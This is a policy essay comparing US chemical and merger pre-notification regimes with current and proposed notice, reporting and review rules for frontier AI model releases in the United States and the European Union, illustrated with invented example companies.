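# Designing mandatory notification before frontier AI release: lessons from chemical notices and merger filings

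## What is a notification regime, and how do chemical and merger notices work?

A notification regime requires someone to tell a regulator before acting and then wait a set time, during which the regulator may intervene. United States law has used such regimes for half a century in two unrelated fields. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes or imports a new chemical. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act), the parties to a large merger must notify the two federal antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, before they close the deal. Several 2026 proposals would extend this approach to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, by requiring developers to notify the government before releasing one.

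Congress passed both laws in 1976. The HSR Act dates from September 30 and is part of the Clayton Act, the antitrust statute of 1914. It is codified at 15 U.S.C. § 18a. TSCA became law on October 11, according to J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides.

A notification regime requires people to tell an authority before they act, but they don't need its permission. In England, for example, the organizers of a protest march must normally give the police six days' written notice, and the police can use that time to impose conditions on the route. Notification is easy to confuse with three other kinds of rule. Under an approval regime, also called licensing, nobody may proceed until the regulator agrees, just as a learner may not drive alone until an examiner passes them. Registration only records a fact, as when parents register a birth and the registrar enters it without judging anything.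 After-the-fact reporting happens once the event is over, as when a driver tells the police about a crash.

If officials do nothing, a company can go ahead under a notification regime but not under an approval regime. Merger review is notification in this strict sense. Chemical review started out that way, and the filing is still called a "notice," but it has moved much closer to approval because since 2016 the EPA has had to make a finding on every new chemical before manufacture can start.

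### Why officials want to know beforehand

Both laws respond to information asymmetry, in which one side knows much more than the other. A chemical company knows what its new molecule is, how its workers will handle it and what its toxicology files contain. Two merging companies know why they want to merge, and may have discussed their reasons frankly in internal documents. Without a notice rule, a regulator would first have to find out that the chemical or the deal existed.

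A notice duty gives regulators some of that knowledge. Under the HSR Act, the FTC must design a filing form that gives officials what they need to judge whether a deal may break the antitrust laws. The chemical rules require broader disclosure. According to the EPA's *What Information Must be Submitted about New Chemical Substances?*, the filer must submit all the health and environmental data that it, its parent company or its affiliates possess. It must also describe any other data that it knows of or could reasonably find. If relevant new data turn up during the review, the filer has ten days to submit them. A notice cannot provide data that nobody has gathered, but the EPA can require new testing in that case.

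The other reason to require notice beforehand is that some acts are hard to undo. The FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* describes this problem in merger law. Before the HSR Act, companies could, and often did, close a merger before officials had a proper chance to study it. The agencies then had to sue, and consumers bore the harm during the long litigation. Even when an agency proved in court that a merger was unlawful, traditional principles of equity (the rules that guide judges in choosing a remedy) often ruled out breaking up the company, and the agencies write that the harm then "continued indefinitely."

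The agencies' account calls for some caution because it explains the origin of a power they hold, but it is easy to believe. Once two companies have combined their factories, dismissed duplicate staff and merged their customer lists, a judge can no longer restore the second competitor. The HSR Act lets officials review mergers before they are completed, without changing what counts as an illegal merger.

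Chemicals pose the same problem, because banning a substance does not remove what has already spread through a river or built up in workers' bodies. The EPA's *Basic Information for the Review of New Chemicals* describes the agency's new chemicals program as a "gatekeeper" that can attach conditions to a chemical, up to a ban on production, before it enters commerce.

Requiring notice in advance mostly delays people who were going to do no harm. Both laws reduce the delay by exempting classes of chemicals or deals that officials consider unlikely to cause trouble, and by letting officials end the wait early.

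### One chemical, from laboratory to market

Suppose a company called Marlow Resins has developed a hardening agent for factory floor paint. Marlow and its product are invented, but a real company would follow the steps described here.

Marlow must first find out whether its chemical is legally "new." The EPA keeps a list, the TSCA Inventory, of chemicals that were already in commerce when the law passed or that have since gone through review and into production. Any chemical not on the list is new, even if chemists know it well. Part of the Inventory is confidential, so searching the public version may not settle the question. If it doesn't, Marlow can get an answer from the EPA by filing a Bona Fide Intent to Manufacture notice.

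The hardening agent is not on the list. The research and development exemption has allowed Marlow to make small batches in its laboratory without telling anyone. A low-volume exemption allows production of up to 10,000 kilograms a year after a shorter review, but Marlow plans to sell 50,000 kilograms a year, so it needs the full procedure.

That procedure starts with a premanufacture notice (PMN), which Marlow must file at least 90 days before it begins production. An importer would have to do the same, because TSCA treats importing as manufacturing. The EPA encourages companies to ask for a meeting before filing. Marlow submits the notice through the agency's electronic system. It covers the chemical's identity and structure, the production process, expected volume, byproducts, intended uses, environmental releases, disposal and human exposure, along with the test data described above. If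 required information is missing, the EPA may declare the notice incomplete and stop its review.

The EPA replies with a notice number and the date the review began. Within five working days of receiving the notice, it must also publish a short announcement in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under section 5 of TSCA (*Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2604* of the U.S. Code), the announcement normally identifies the chemical only by its generic class, so a competitor would learn that a new hardening agent is coming but not its formula.

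The EPA's *PMN Review Process* sets out the stages of the scientific review that follows. Chemists identify the substance, a "Structure Activity Team" infers its likely behavior from its molecular structure, other staff estimate releases and exposure, and the case moves toward a regulatory decision. Cox (2024) explains in a presentation that reviewers must assess both exposure and hazard to judge risk. Exposure is how much of the substance will reach workers, consumers, the general population and wildlife, and hazard is what it does to the people and other organisms it reaches. A highly toxic substance that stays inside sealed equipment may pose less risk than a mildly toxic one that workers spray all day.

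The company often has few test results to offer, so the EPA relies on comparison and modeling. It sorts new chemicals into categories by shared chemical and toxicological properties, and it uses predictive tools to estimate where a substance will go and who will come into contact with it.

The review must end in one of five findings, according to the EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). The EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* gives the consequence of each. The most favorable finding for Marlow would be that the hardening agent is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. Marlow could then start production immediately, even before the review period ended. The least favorable would be that the agent does present an unreasonable risk, in which case the EPA must restrict or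 ban it to the extent needed to protect people and the environment.

Three further findings all lead to an order under section 5(e) of TSCA, which limits or prohibits production and use and may require testing:

- The EPA has too little information to evaluate the chemical.
- The EPA lacks sufficient information, and the chemical may present an unreasonable risk.
- The company will make the chemical in substantial quantities, and large amounts may reach the environment or people may have significant exposure to it.

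Suppose the EPA has no data on the effects of inhaling the hardening agent, which Marlow's customers will spray. The agency finds that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. Its order lets Marlow go ahead if workers wear respirators and the factory keeps the chemical out of waterways, and it requires an inhalation study before production passes a certain volume. The EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* would count this chemical as allowed to commercialize with restrictions, a category between unrestricted entry to the market and no entry.

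The order binds Marlow but not a rival that later copies the product. So within 90 days the EPA must also consider a significant new use rule, which would require anyone planning a use named in the rule to file a new notice and wait for a review first. Here the rule could name spraying without a respirator.

Marlow must still send the EPA a notice of commencement within 30 days of making its first commercial batch. The chemical joins the Inventory when the agency receives a complete notice. It then counts as an existing chemical, which other companies can make without a PMN. If Marlow drops the product before production, the chemical stays off the Inventory and remains new. The system therefore combines notification with registration, through the Inventory, and after-the-fact reporting, through the notice of commencement.

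### One merger, from signing to closing

Now suppose that Calder Foods, a supermarket chain, agrees to buy its rival Northfield Markets for $900 million. These companies are invented too.

Whether Calder and Northfield must file depends on the value of the deal and, for smaller deals, on the size of the companies. The FTC adjusts the thresholds every year; from February 2025 the minimum deal value was $126.4 million. Their $900 million deal is far above that, so each company files with both antitrust agencies. They describe the deal, their own businesses and the industry on a form whose contents the FTC sets by rule. A federal court struck down a longer version of that form in February 2026, and the agencies resumed accepting the older one while they appealed.

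Complete filings start a waiting period of 30 days, or 15 days for a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer (a bid made directly to shareholders for their shares). Calder may not take over Northfield during that time.

The FTC and the Department of Justice both receive the filing, but only one will investigate. Their staff consult to decide which. The agencies call this choice of agency "clearance," which can confuse newcomers because in ordinary business talk a merger that has "cleared" may go ahead. This example assumes that the FTC takes the supermarket deal.

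By the end of the 30 days, the FTC can end the waiting period early, let it expire, or issue a Second Request for more information. Calder and Northfield can close the deal in the first two cases, but must keep waiting if they receive a Second Request. The FTC will then want business documents and data on products, market conditions and likely competitive effects. For supermarkets, that might include local prices, plans for new stores and what executives wrote about each other's chains. FTC staff may also interview employees and other people who know the industry, sometimes under oath.

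The second phase ends 30 days after both companies have "substantially complied" with the request, so its length depends partly on how quickly they respond. The companies can agree to give the agency more time. Otherwise, only a federal district court can extend the period.

The FTC must then drop the investigation, negotiate a settlement, or ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the deal until a full trial. In a retail merger, a settlement usually means selling some stores to another company. In June 2025, for instance, the FTC required the sale of 35 gas stations as part of Alimentation Couche-Tard's $1.57 billion purchase of stations from Giant Eagle.

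Because it needs a court order, the agency cannot stop a merger merely by objecting to it. Two cases from 2025 had opposite outcomes. When the FTC challenged the $945 million purchase of JenaValve Technology by Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart valves, the judge granted the injunction and the companies abandoned the deal. When the FTC sued to stop GTCR from combining two makers of coatings for medical devices, the judge ruled against the agency. The agencies still consider the GTCR suit useful because it prompted the companies to sell part of one coatings business.

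Calder and Northfield can close their merger when the waiting period ends, unless a court stops them. Under the U.S. Code, an agency's failure to act does not bar a later challenge to the same merger.

### The two legal tests

A waiting period is of little use unless officials have a standard to apply. The EPA asks whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment," a phrase TSCA does not define. An older EPA page, drawing on the law's legislative history, explained that officials weighed the probability and severity of harm against the effect of regulation on society's access to the chemical's benefits. Under the current text, officials must decide "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors." If Marlow's hardening agent endangered the painters who spray it, the EPA could not weigh the quality of the floors against that danger. Officials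 must also consider groups that face greater exposure or are more susceptible to harm.

That wording seems unlikely to change for now. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, a law firm's commentary on the November elections, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might renew TSCA's fee provisions but probably wouldn't make more substantive changes.

The merger test comes from section 7 of the Clayton Act, which predates the HSR Act by six decades. It forbids a deal if the result "may be substantially to lessen competition," or if the deal would tend to produce a monopoly. Lande, Newman and Slaughter (2025) argue in *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law* that judges, officials and scholars have almost all concentrated on the competition test and neglected the monopoly test. In practice, the usual question is whether a deal may substantially lessen competition.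 If Calder and Northfield run the only two supermarkets in each of a dozen towns, the FTC would argue that shoppers there are likely to pay more once one company owns both.

Both tests require a prediction, because nobody has yet sold the chemical or merged the stores. But merger officials can use today's competition as a baseline and study years of prices and sales to judge what the deal would remove, whereas a new chemical may have no such history.

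The laws also treat ignorance differently, and this seems to me the deeper contrast between them.

A lack of enough information to evaluate a chemical is a legal ground for the EPA to issue an order restricting it, so uncertainty counts against the filer. In merger review, uncertainty mostly counts against the government. An antitrust agency that lacks information can prolong the wait by issuing a Second Request, but it must eventually present evidence to a judge that the merger may harm competition.

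| | New chemicals (TSCA) | Large mergers (HSR Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | The company that plans to make or import the chemical | Buyer and seller, each with both antitrust agencies |
| Trigger | The chemical is not on the TSCA Inventory, or the company plans a significant new use, and no exemption applies | The deal's value passes a yearly threshold; for smaller deals the companies' size matters too |
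| Clock | 90 days, which the EPA may extend by up to 90 more | 30 days; after a Second Request, until 30 days after both companies substantially comply |
| Test | Unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment, leaving costs aside | Effect may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly |
| Who must act | The EPA must make a finding, and take any action it requires, before production starts | The agency must win a court order to stop the deal; otherwise the companies may close |

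## What must AI developers already tell governments before releasing a model?

No US law requires AI developers to notify the government about a new frontier model and then wait before releasing it. Among the state laws on frontier AI, only California's was in force in December 2026, and it requires developers to publish a report by the day of release. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply on January 1, 2027. Developers can volunteer their models for federal testing. The European Union requires developers to give notice, but it doesn't impose a waiting period.

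Rules can require a developer to notify an authority, to publish information for everyone, or to have someone outside the company review the model or its paperwork. Publication may happen as late as the moment of release. The chemical and merger laws combine notice with time for review, whereas the AI rules mostly require only one of the three.

### Federal reporting, then testing by agreement

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 and President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), and the results of their safety tests. The order set no waiting period, so a company could release its model at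 any time after reporting.

Testing by agreement continued after the change of president. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

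This counts as review, since government scientists work with the model itself and don't have to rely on the company's description of it. But CAISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model, and it can't block the release of a model it's concerned about.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump's own order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a second voluntary channel. It is mostly about cybersecurity. Its section on frontier models would let the government, and then selected outside organizations, work with a powerful new model early enough to strengthen their defenses. The procedure runs as follows:

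1. Officials build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing reaches that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.
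3. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The executive order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than its public release. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a window before public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) called it "pre-publication access," and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described previews before models reach the public. Neither description is false, because the public normally gets access last.

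Suppose a developer plans to release a model to a group of banks and utilities on September 30 and to everyone else on November 15. Government access could begin on August 31, which would give officials 30 days with the model before the banks and utilities got it and 76 days before the public did. If both releases happened on the same day, officials would have at most 30 days. The order sets no minimum gap between the two releases.

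The framework in the June order provides for "up to" 30 days. That is a maximum, unlike the HSR Act's 30-day wait, so a developer that offered a week, or nothing, would break no rule.

Developers can't check themselves whether the order covers a model, because the benchmark is classified. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate." Marlow Resins, the invented chemical company, had a milder version of this problem because the TSCA Inventory is partly confidential. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

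The order also doesn't give the NSA director a standard for deciding whether a covered model should be released. Designation allows for early access and has no other legal effect. The order bars reading its frontier-model section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." That clause limits what officials can do under the order, but it doesn't stop Congress from passing a law. The clause doesn't mention a requirement only to notify the government, and the order doesn't create one.

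Earlier drafts of the order set a longer early-access period of 90 days, the same as the basic review period for a new chemical, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). It is less clear when the period was shortened. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. Either that draft already had the shorter period, or the period was one of the few things changed afterward.

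### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished by the August 1 deadline. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Staff from large technology companies went to the White House on August 4 to go through it.

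*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said it concentrates on the top products of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These cheaper models did not yet match the best American ones, which may explain the exemption. If the report is right, though, the exemption fits poorly with the case for requiring notice before acts that are hard to undo, because a company can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas it can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers.

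In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter from a coalition of more than 25 organizations from left and right, asking the White House to publish the framework. The White House had previewed it with selected companies, but not with most smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarized the letter's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories because they have seen the rules and others have not.

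The argument is strongest for a small company building a closed model, which may have to decide whether to approach the government without knowing what the government will ask for. Open-weight developers would have less to lose if the framework exempts them, but they can't confirm that without seeing the text. The June order calls for a classified benchmark, and there is a fair case for that, since a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to procedures, deadlines and confidentiality terms, and the order doesn't call for the framework to be classified.

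The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and appears to remain so in December. On September 29 the administration released another executive order and an accord with AI companies. When they were released, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump has called it "morally binding."

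Trump then named a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers at its first meeting but, according to the White House, discussed no new laws or rules. Nothing public indicates that the task force has changed the June framework.

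One of the task force's projects could become a form of mandatory notice, though companies would be reporting incidents after they happened. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, is to build a system through which laboratories warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

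### What the states require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. "Large" developers, whose annual revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeds $500 million, have heavier duties.

A frontier developer must post a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. Every developer's report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously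 injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

The developer must publish the report but doesn't have to send it to any official, and the report can come out at the same moment as the model. The company conducts the review itself. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it weighs its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

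California's definition of deployment could matter under the June order. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Lending a model to the NSA for testing would therefore not count, but giving it to a bank to find flaws in the bank's own systems probably would. The developer would then have to post its transparency report when trusted partners such as the bank got the model, possibly weeks before the public could use it.

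California officials receive two kinds of filing directly. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Because a company may use a model internally well before releasing it, the state could first learn of an unreleased system from this confidential summary. But the developer can choose a different reasonable schedule, and filing the summary doesn't delay the model's use or release.

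The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, closely follows California's law, with the same thresholds and transparency report, but it cuts the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs and sets its casualty threshold at 100 people, but the amended text contains neither figure.

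New York also has a registration requirement that resembles notice. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. It lasts two years unless the ownership of the model or the reported information changes, and the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day. The developer may proceed once it has filed and paid its share of the office's costs. The office can consider further reporting requirements, so its rules may eventually require more.

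Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 over the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The law requires a similar disclosure statement every year, starting January 1, 2027. From 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that is new in US law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

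The audit is an outside review, but a private firm conducts it and checks whether the company has complied with the law. A developer could release several models between audits. The transparency reports seem to fall due sooner, from January 2027, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the first chamber passed, gives them no start date of their own. That is a year before developers must have the risk framework that the reports are supposed to draw on.

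Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. That seems right for what developers must publish. None of the three states requires a waiting period before release, so the national standard doesn't include one either.

### Notice in the European Union

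The EU's AI Act comes closest to the notification regimes of the previous section because it makes developers tell a regulator about a particular model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue in its notice that the model doesn't belong in this class (European Commission, *Article 52*). If the developer doesn't send a notice and the Commission finds out about the model, the Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*).

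The notice can come long before release. A developer planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations would pass the threshold a fifth of the way through, but the two weeks would start as soon as it settled the plan, because it would then know that the run would pass the threshold. According to *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this is possible because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance.

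The drawback of early notice is that the Commission learns about a model before anyone knows what it can do. The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold. A second document, the model report, describes the model's risks and safeguards. Developers agree to give this report to the Commission's AI Office by the time they put the model on the market if they sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary way of complying with the Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that developers must complete the Code's risk management process before releasing such a model in the EU, and again before a significant update.

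The Commission may receive one filing months before release with little information about risk, and another around the time of release with much more. Neither filing starts a review period, so a developer that has notified the Commission and finished its own assessment can release the model without waiting for an answer.

### Filing without waiting

| Arrangement | What the developer does | Kind of duty | Must it wait? |
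|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Lets government scientists test the model | Voluntary review | No |
| June 2026 order | May offer access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Voluntary notice and review | No |
| California, in force | Posts a transparency report by the time of deployment | Publication | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Posts the same report; keeps a disclosure statement on file | Publication and registration | Only until it has filed and paid |
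| Illinois, from January 2027 | As in New York; yearly outside audit from 2028 | Publication and registration, later a compliance audit | Only until it has filed and paid |
| EU AI Act, in force | Notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting or foreseeing the threshold | Notice | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Gives the AI Office a model report by market release | Notice, for companies that sign | No |

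New York and Illinois require developers to file before deploying a model, but the filing is about the company rather than the model. The June order provides time for officials to examine a model, but developers don't have to grant it. Several bills and company proposals from 2026 would require developers both to file and to wait before release, but none is law.

Tarn AI, an invented developer with $2 billion in revenue, has used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model and wants to release it to customers on Monday, December 14, 2026. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, it should have notified the European Commission long before then. In the United States, it publishes its transparency report that morning and releases the model.

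Suppose a California official reads Tarn's report and finds the summary of biological risk alarming. If Tarn left out a required summary or made a false statement about the risk, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the report is complete and honest, Tarn has complied with SB 53, and the official has no power under that law to suspend the release for further review. In January, Tarn would also need a disclosure statement on file in New York and Illinois, with its address and the names of its contacts.

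## What should trigger a notice, and at what point in a model's life?

Chemical companies must file if a substance is new, and merging companies must file if their deal is large. Both tests are proxies for danger, which officials can't judge until they have reviewed the filing. A frontier AI law would also need a proxy, and it would have to specify when in a model's life developers must file.

### Newness and size

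The TSCA Inventory now lists more than 86,000 chemicals, and a company checks whether its substance is new by comparing its molecular identity with those on the list. According to the EPA's *About the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory*, the first version, published in 1979, drew on companies' reports of chemicals that had been in commerce since January 1975. Those chemicals were listed because companies already made or imported them, not because officials had found them safe. A company therefore has to file a notice for a harmless new molecule but may not have to for a hazardous old one.

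The identity test also misses changes in a substance's properties when its molecule stays the same. The EPA acknowledges that very small particles of a known chemical can be stronger or more reactive than the same chemical in bulk. But the agency decided in 2007 that small size alone doesn't make a substance new, according to Technology Law Source's *EPA Explains Nanoscale Materials Are Not Necessarily New Chemical Substances Under TSCA* (2007). If the molecule is already on the Inventory, the nanoscale version counts as existing too. Similarly, an AI model with unchanged weights can do very different things once it has a web browser and permission to run code.

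The merger test relies on money. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) gives the figures that took effect on February 17, 2026. Leaving exemptions aside, they work like this:

- Nobody files for a deal worth $133.9 million or less.
- Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the parties file only if one has at least $267.8 million in annual sales or assets and the other has at least $26.8 million. (For some targets outside manufacturing, only assets count toward the lower figure.)
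- Above $535.5 million, the parties file however small either of them is.

Calder's $900 million purchase of Northfield falls in the top band. The HSR Act ties the thresholds to gross national product, so the FTC updates them each year by arithmetic and doesn't have to reargue where to set them.

Deal size is a rough guide to which mergers raise antitrust concerns. In fiscal year 2025, the FTC and Department of Justice issued Second Requests in none of the 61 reported deals under $150 million and in 2.7% of those between $1 billion and $10 billion. The rate was 21% above $10 billion, but that was only four of 19 deals. Two of the agencies' 18 enforcement actions that year concerned deals not reported under the HSR Act. The agencies could still act because the antitrust laws apply to mergers of any size, and the threshold only determines who must notify officials in advance. An AI law could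 likewise exempt models below a threshold from notice without certifying them as safe.

### What exempt companies must still do

An exemption can mean anything from a shorter review to no contact with the regulator. The low-volume exemption shortens the review, but a company must still file at least 30 days before it starts production. Marlow planned to produce too much to qualify. The EPA's *Low Volume Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* explains that an exempt company must keep to the uses, production site and exposure controls in its filing. Most changes to these require another filing 30 days ahead.

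The low-volume exemption's limit was 1,000 kilograms a year until the EPA raised it to 10,000 in a 1995 rule. A later rule from the EPA (2024) tightened the exemption by requiring the agency's approval before manufacture begins and by excluding PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, at any volume. From June 2016 to April 2025, the EPA received more low-volume filings (2,563, including changes to earlier ones) than standard PMNs (2,385).

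The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024) allows companies to make small quantities of a chemical solely for research without an application. A technically qualified person must use the substance or directly supervise its use, and the company must warn the people working with it of any health risk. The company can sell the substance to other researchers but not to consumers. If the EPA questions whether the company qualifies for the exemption, the company has to prove that it does, according to the EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*.

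Many polymers, which are long chains of repeating molecular units, also need no notice before manufacture. The manufacturer checks the polymer against criteria such as molecular weight, keeps records proving it qualifies, and reports to the EPA by January 31 of the following year. Polymers that break down are ineligible, as are those made from ingredients that aren't on the Inventory. The EPA's *Polymer Exemption for New Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* says that 34% of the PMNs filed before a 1995 amendment would have qualified under the amended rule, which means reviewers had been handling many notices for substances that the agency considered low risk.

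The merger exemptions mostly cover deals that are unlikely to reduce competition or that another agency already reviews. According to the U.S. Code (2017), they include ordinary purchases of goods or real estate, purchases of more shares by an owner that already holds at least half, certain bank deals that need a banking regulator's approval, and stakes of up to 10% bought solely as an investment. The FTC can exempt other kinds of deals by rule if the Justice Department agrees.

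I think the polymer rule is the most useful of these for AI. A developer could release a minor update without notice if it kept test records showing that the update added no dangerous capability, and sent the regulator a yearly list of such updates. The low-volume rule would work less well for AI. Capping a chemical's production limits how many people it can reach, but capping a model's users wouldn't limit harm in the same way, because one user with a capable model could attack thousands of people.

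### When a cleared product changes

Under a significant new use rule, a chemical goes back to review when somebody plans a use listed in the rule, as in the Marlow example. The notice is due at least 90 days before anyone makes or processes the chemical for that use.

The EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* lists four factors for deciding which uses count:

- the projected volume of production
- how far the use changes the type or form of exposure
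- how far it increases the size and duration of exposure
- how companies are likely to make, process, distribute and dispose of the chemical

The agency can write such a rule even for a chemical it found "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, if it identifies other circumstances that would worry it. *Using TSCA for Existing Nanomaterials* (2018) argues for using these rules on nanoscale forms of listed chemicals, which would close the gap in the identity test.

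Companies rarely file these notices. The EPA received 100 of them in almost nine years, out of 2,694 notices of all kinds. Perhaps companies mostly stay within the permitted uses, and the rules work more as limits than as a way back into review. But the count would also be low if companies were failing to file.

For a model, the equivalent would start from the conditions officials assumed when they reviewed it. Suppose they reviewed a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers and only writes text. Giving it tools to send email, spend money or run code would change the type of exposure. Letting it work for days without a person checking would increase the duration, and expanding access from 500 companies to the public would increase the scale. The EU's AI Act already lists the number of registered users among the factors for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

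Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, is harder to cover because someone other than the original developer may do it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as newly covered if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. These thresholds would have excluded small projects, but also fine-tuning that strips a model's safeguards, which can take far less computing.

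A rule of this kind also has to be selective, because developers change their products constantly. If every new tool needed a notice, officials would receive too many filings about minor additions such as calendar plug-ins. The EPA avoids this problem by naming particular uses in advance, but that approach can't cover a use nobody anticipated.

### Compute, capability and company size

Most frontier AI laws start from training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Compute is easy to count and hard to dispute. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, which makes the EU's early notice possible. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, which the Institute for Law & AI published in 2024, sets out these advantages and the main weakness: compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

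Proxies like this can become outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to keep revising the threshold. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, in the paper's words, "ineffective at best."

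Yearly adjustment works for merger thresholds because a growing economy gives officials a reason to move them in only one direction. It would be awkward for thresholds based on training compute, because the right direction depends on what the law is meant to cover. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an approval regime for frontier AI, reports that the computing used to train models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. A threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024 that grew fourfold a year would have reached 1.6 × 10^27 by 2026, which would make sense if the law were meant to cover only the largest models. But a law aimed at dangerous capability would need to lower its threshold over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

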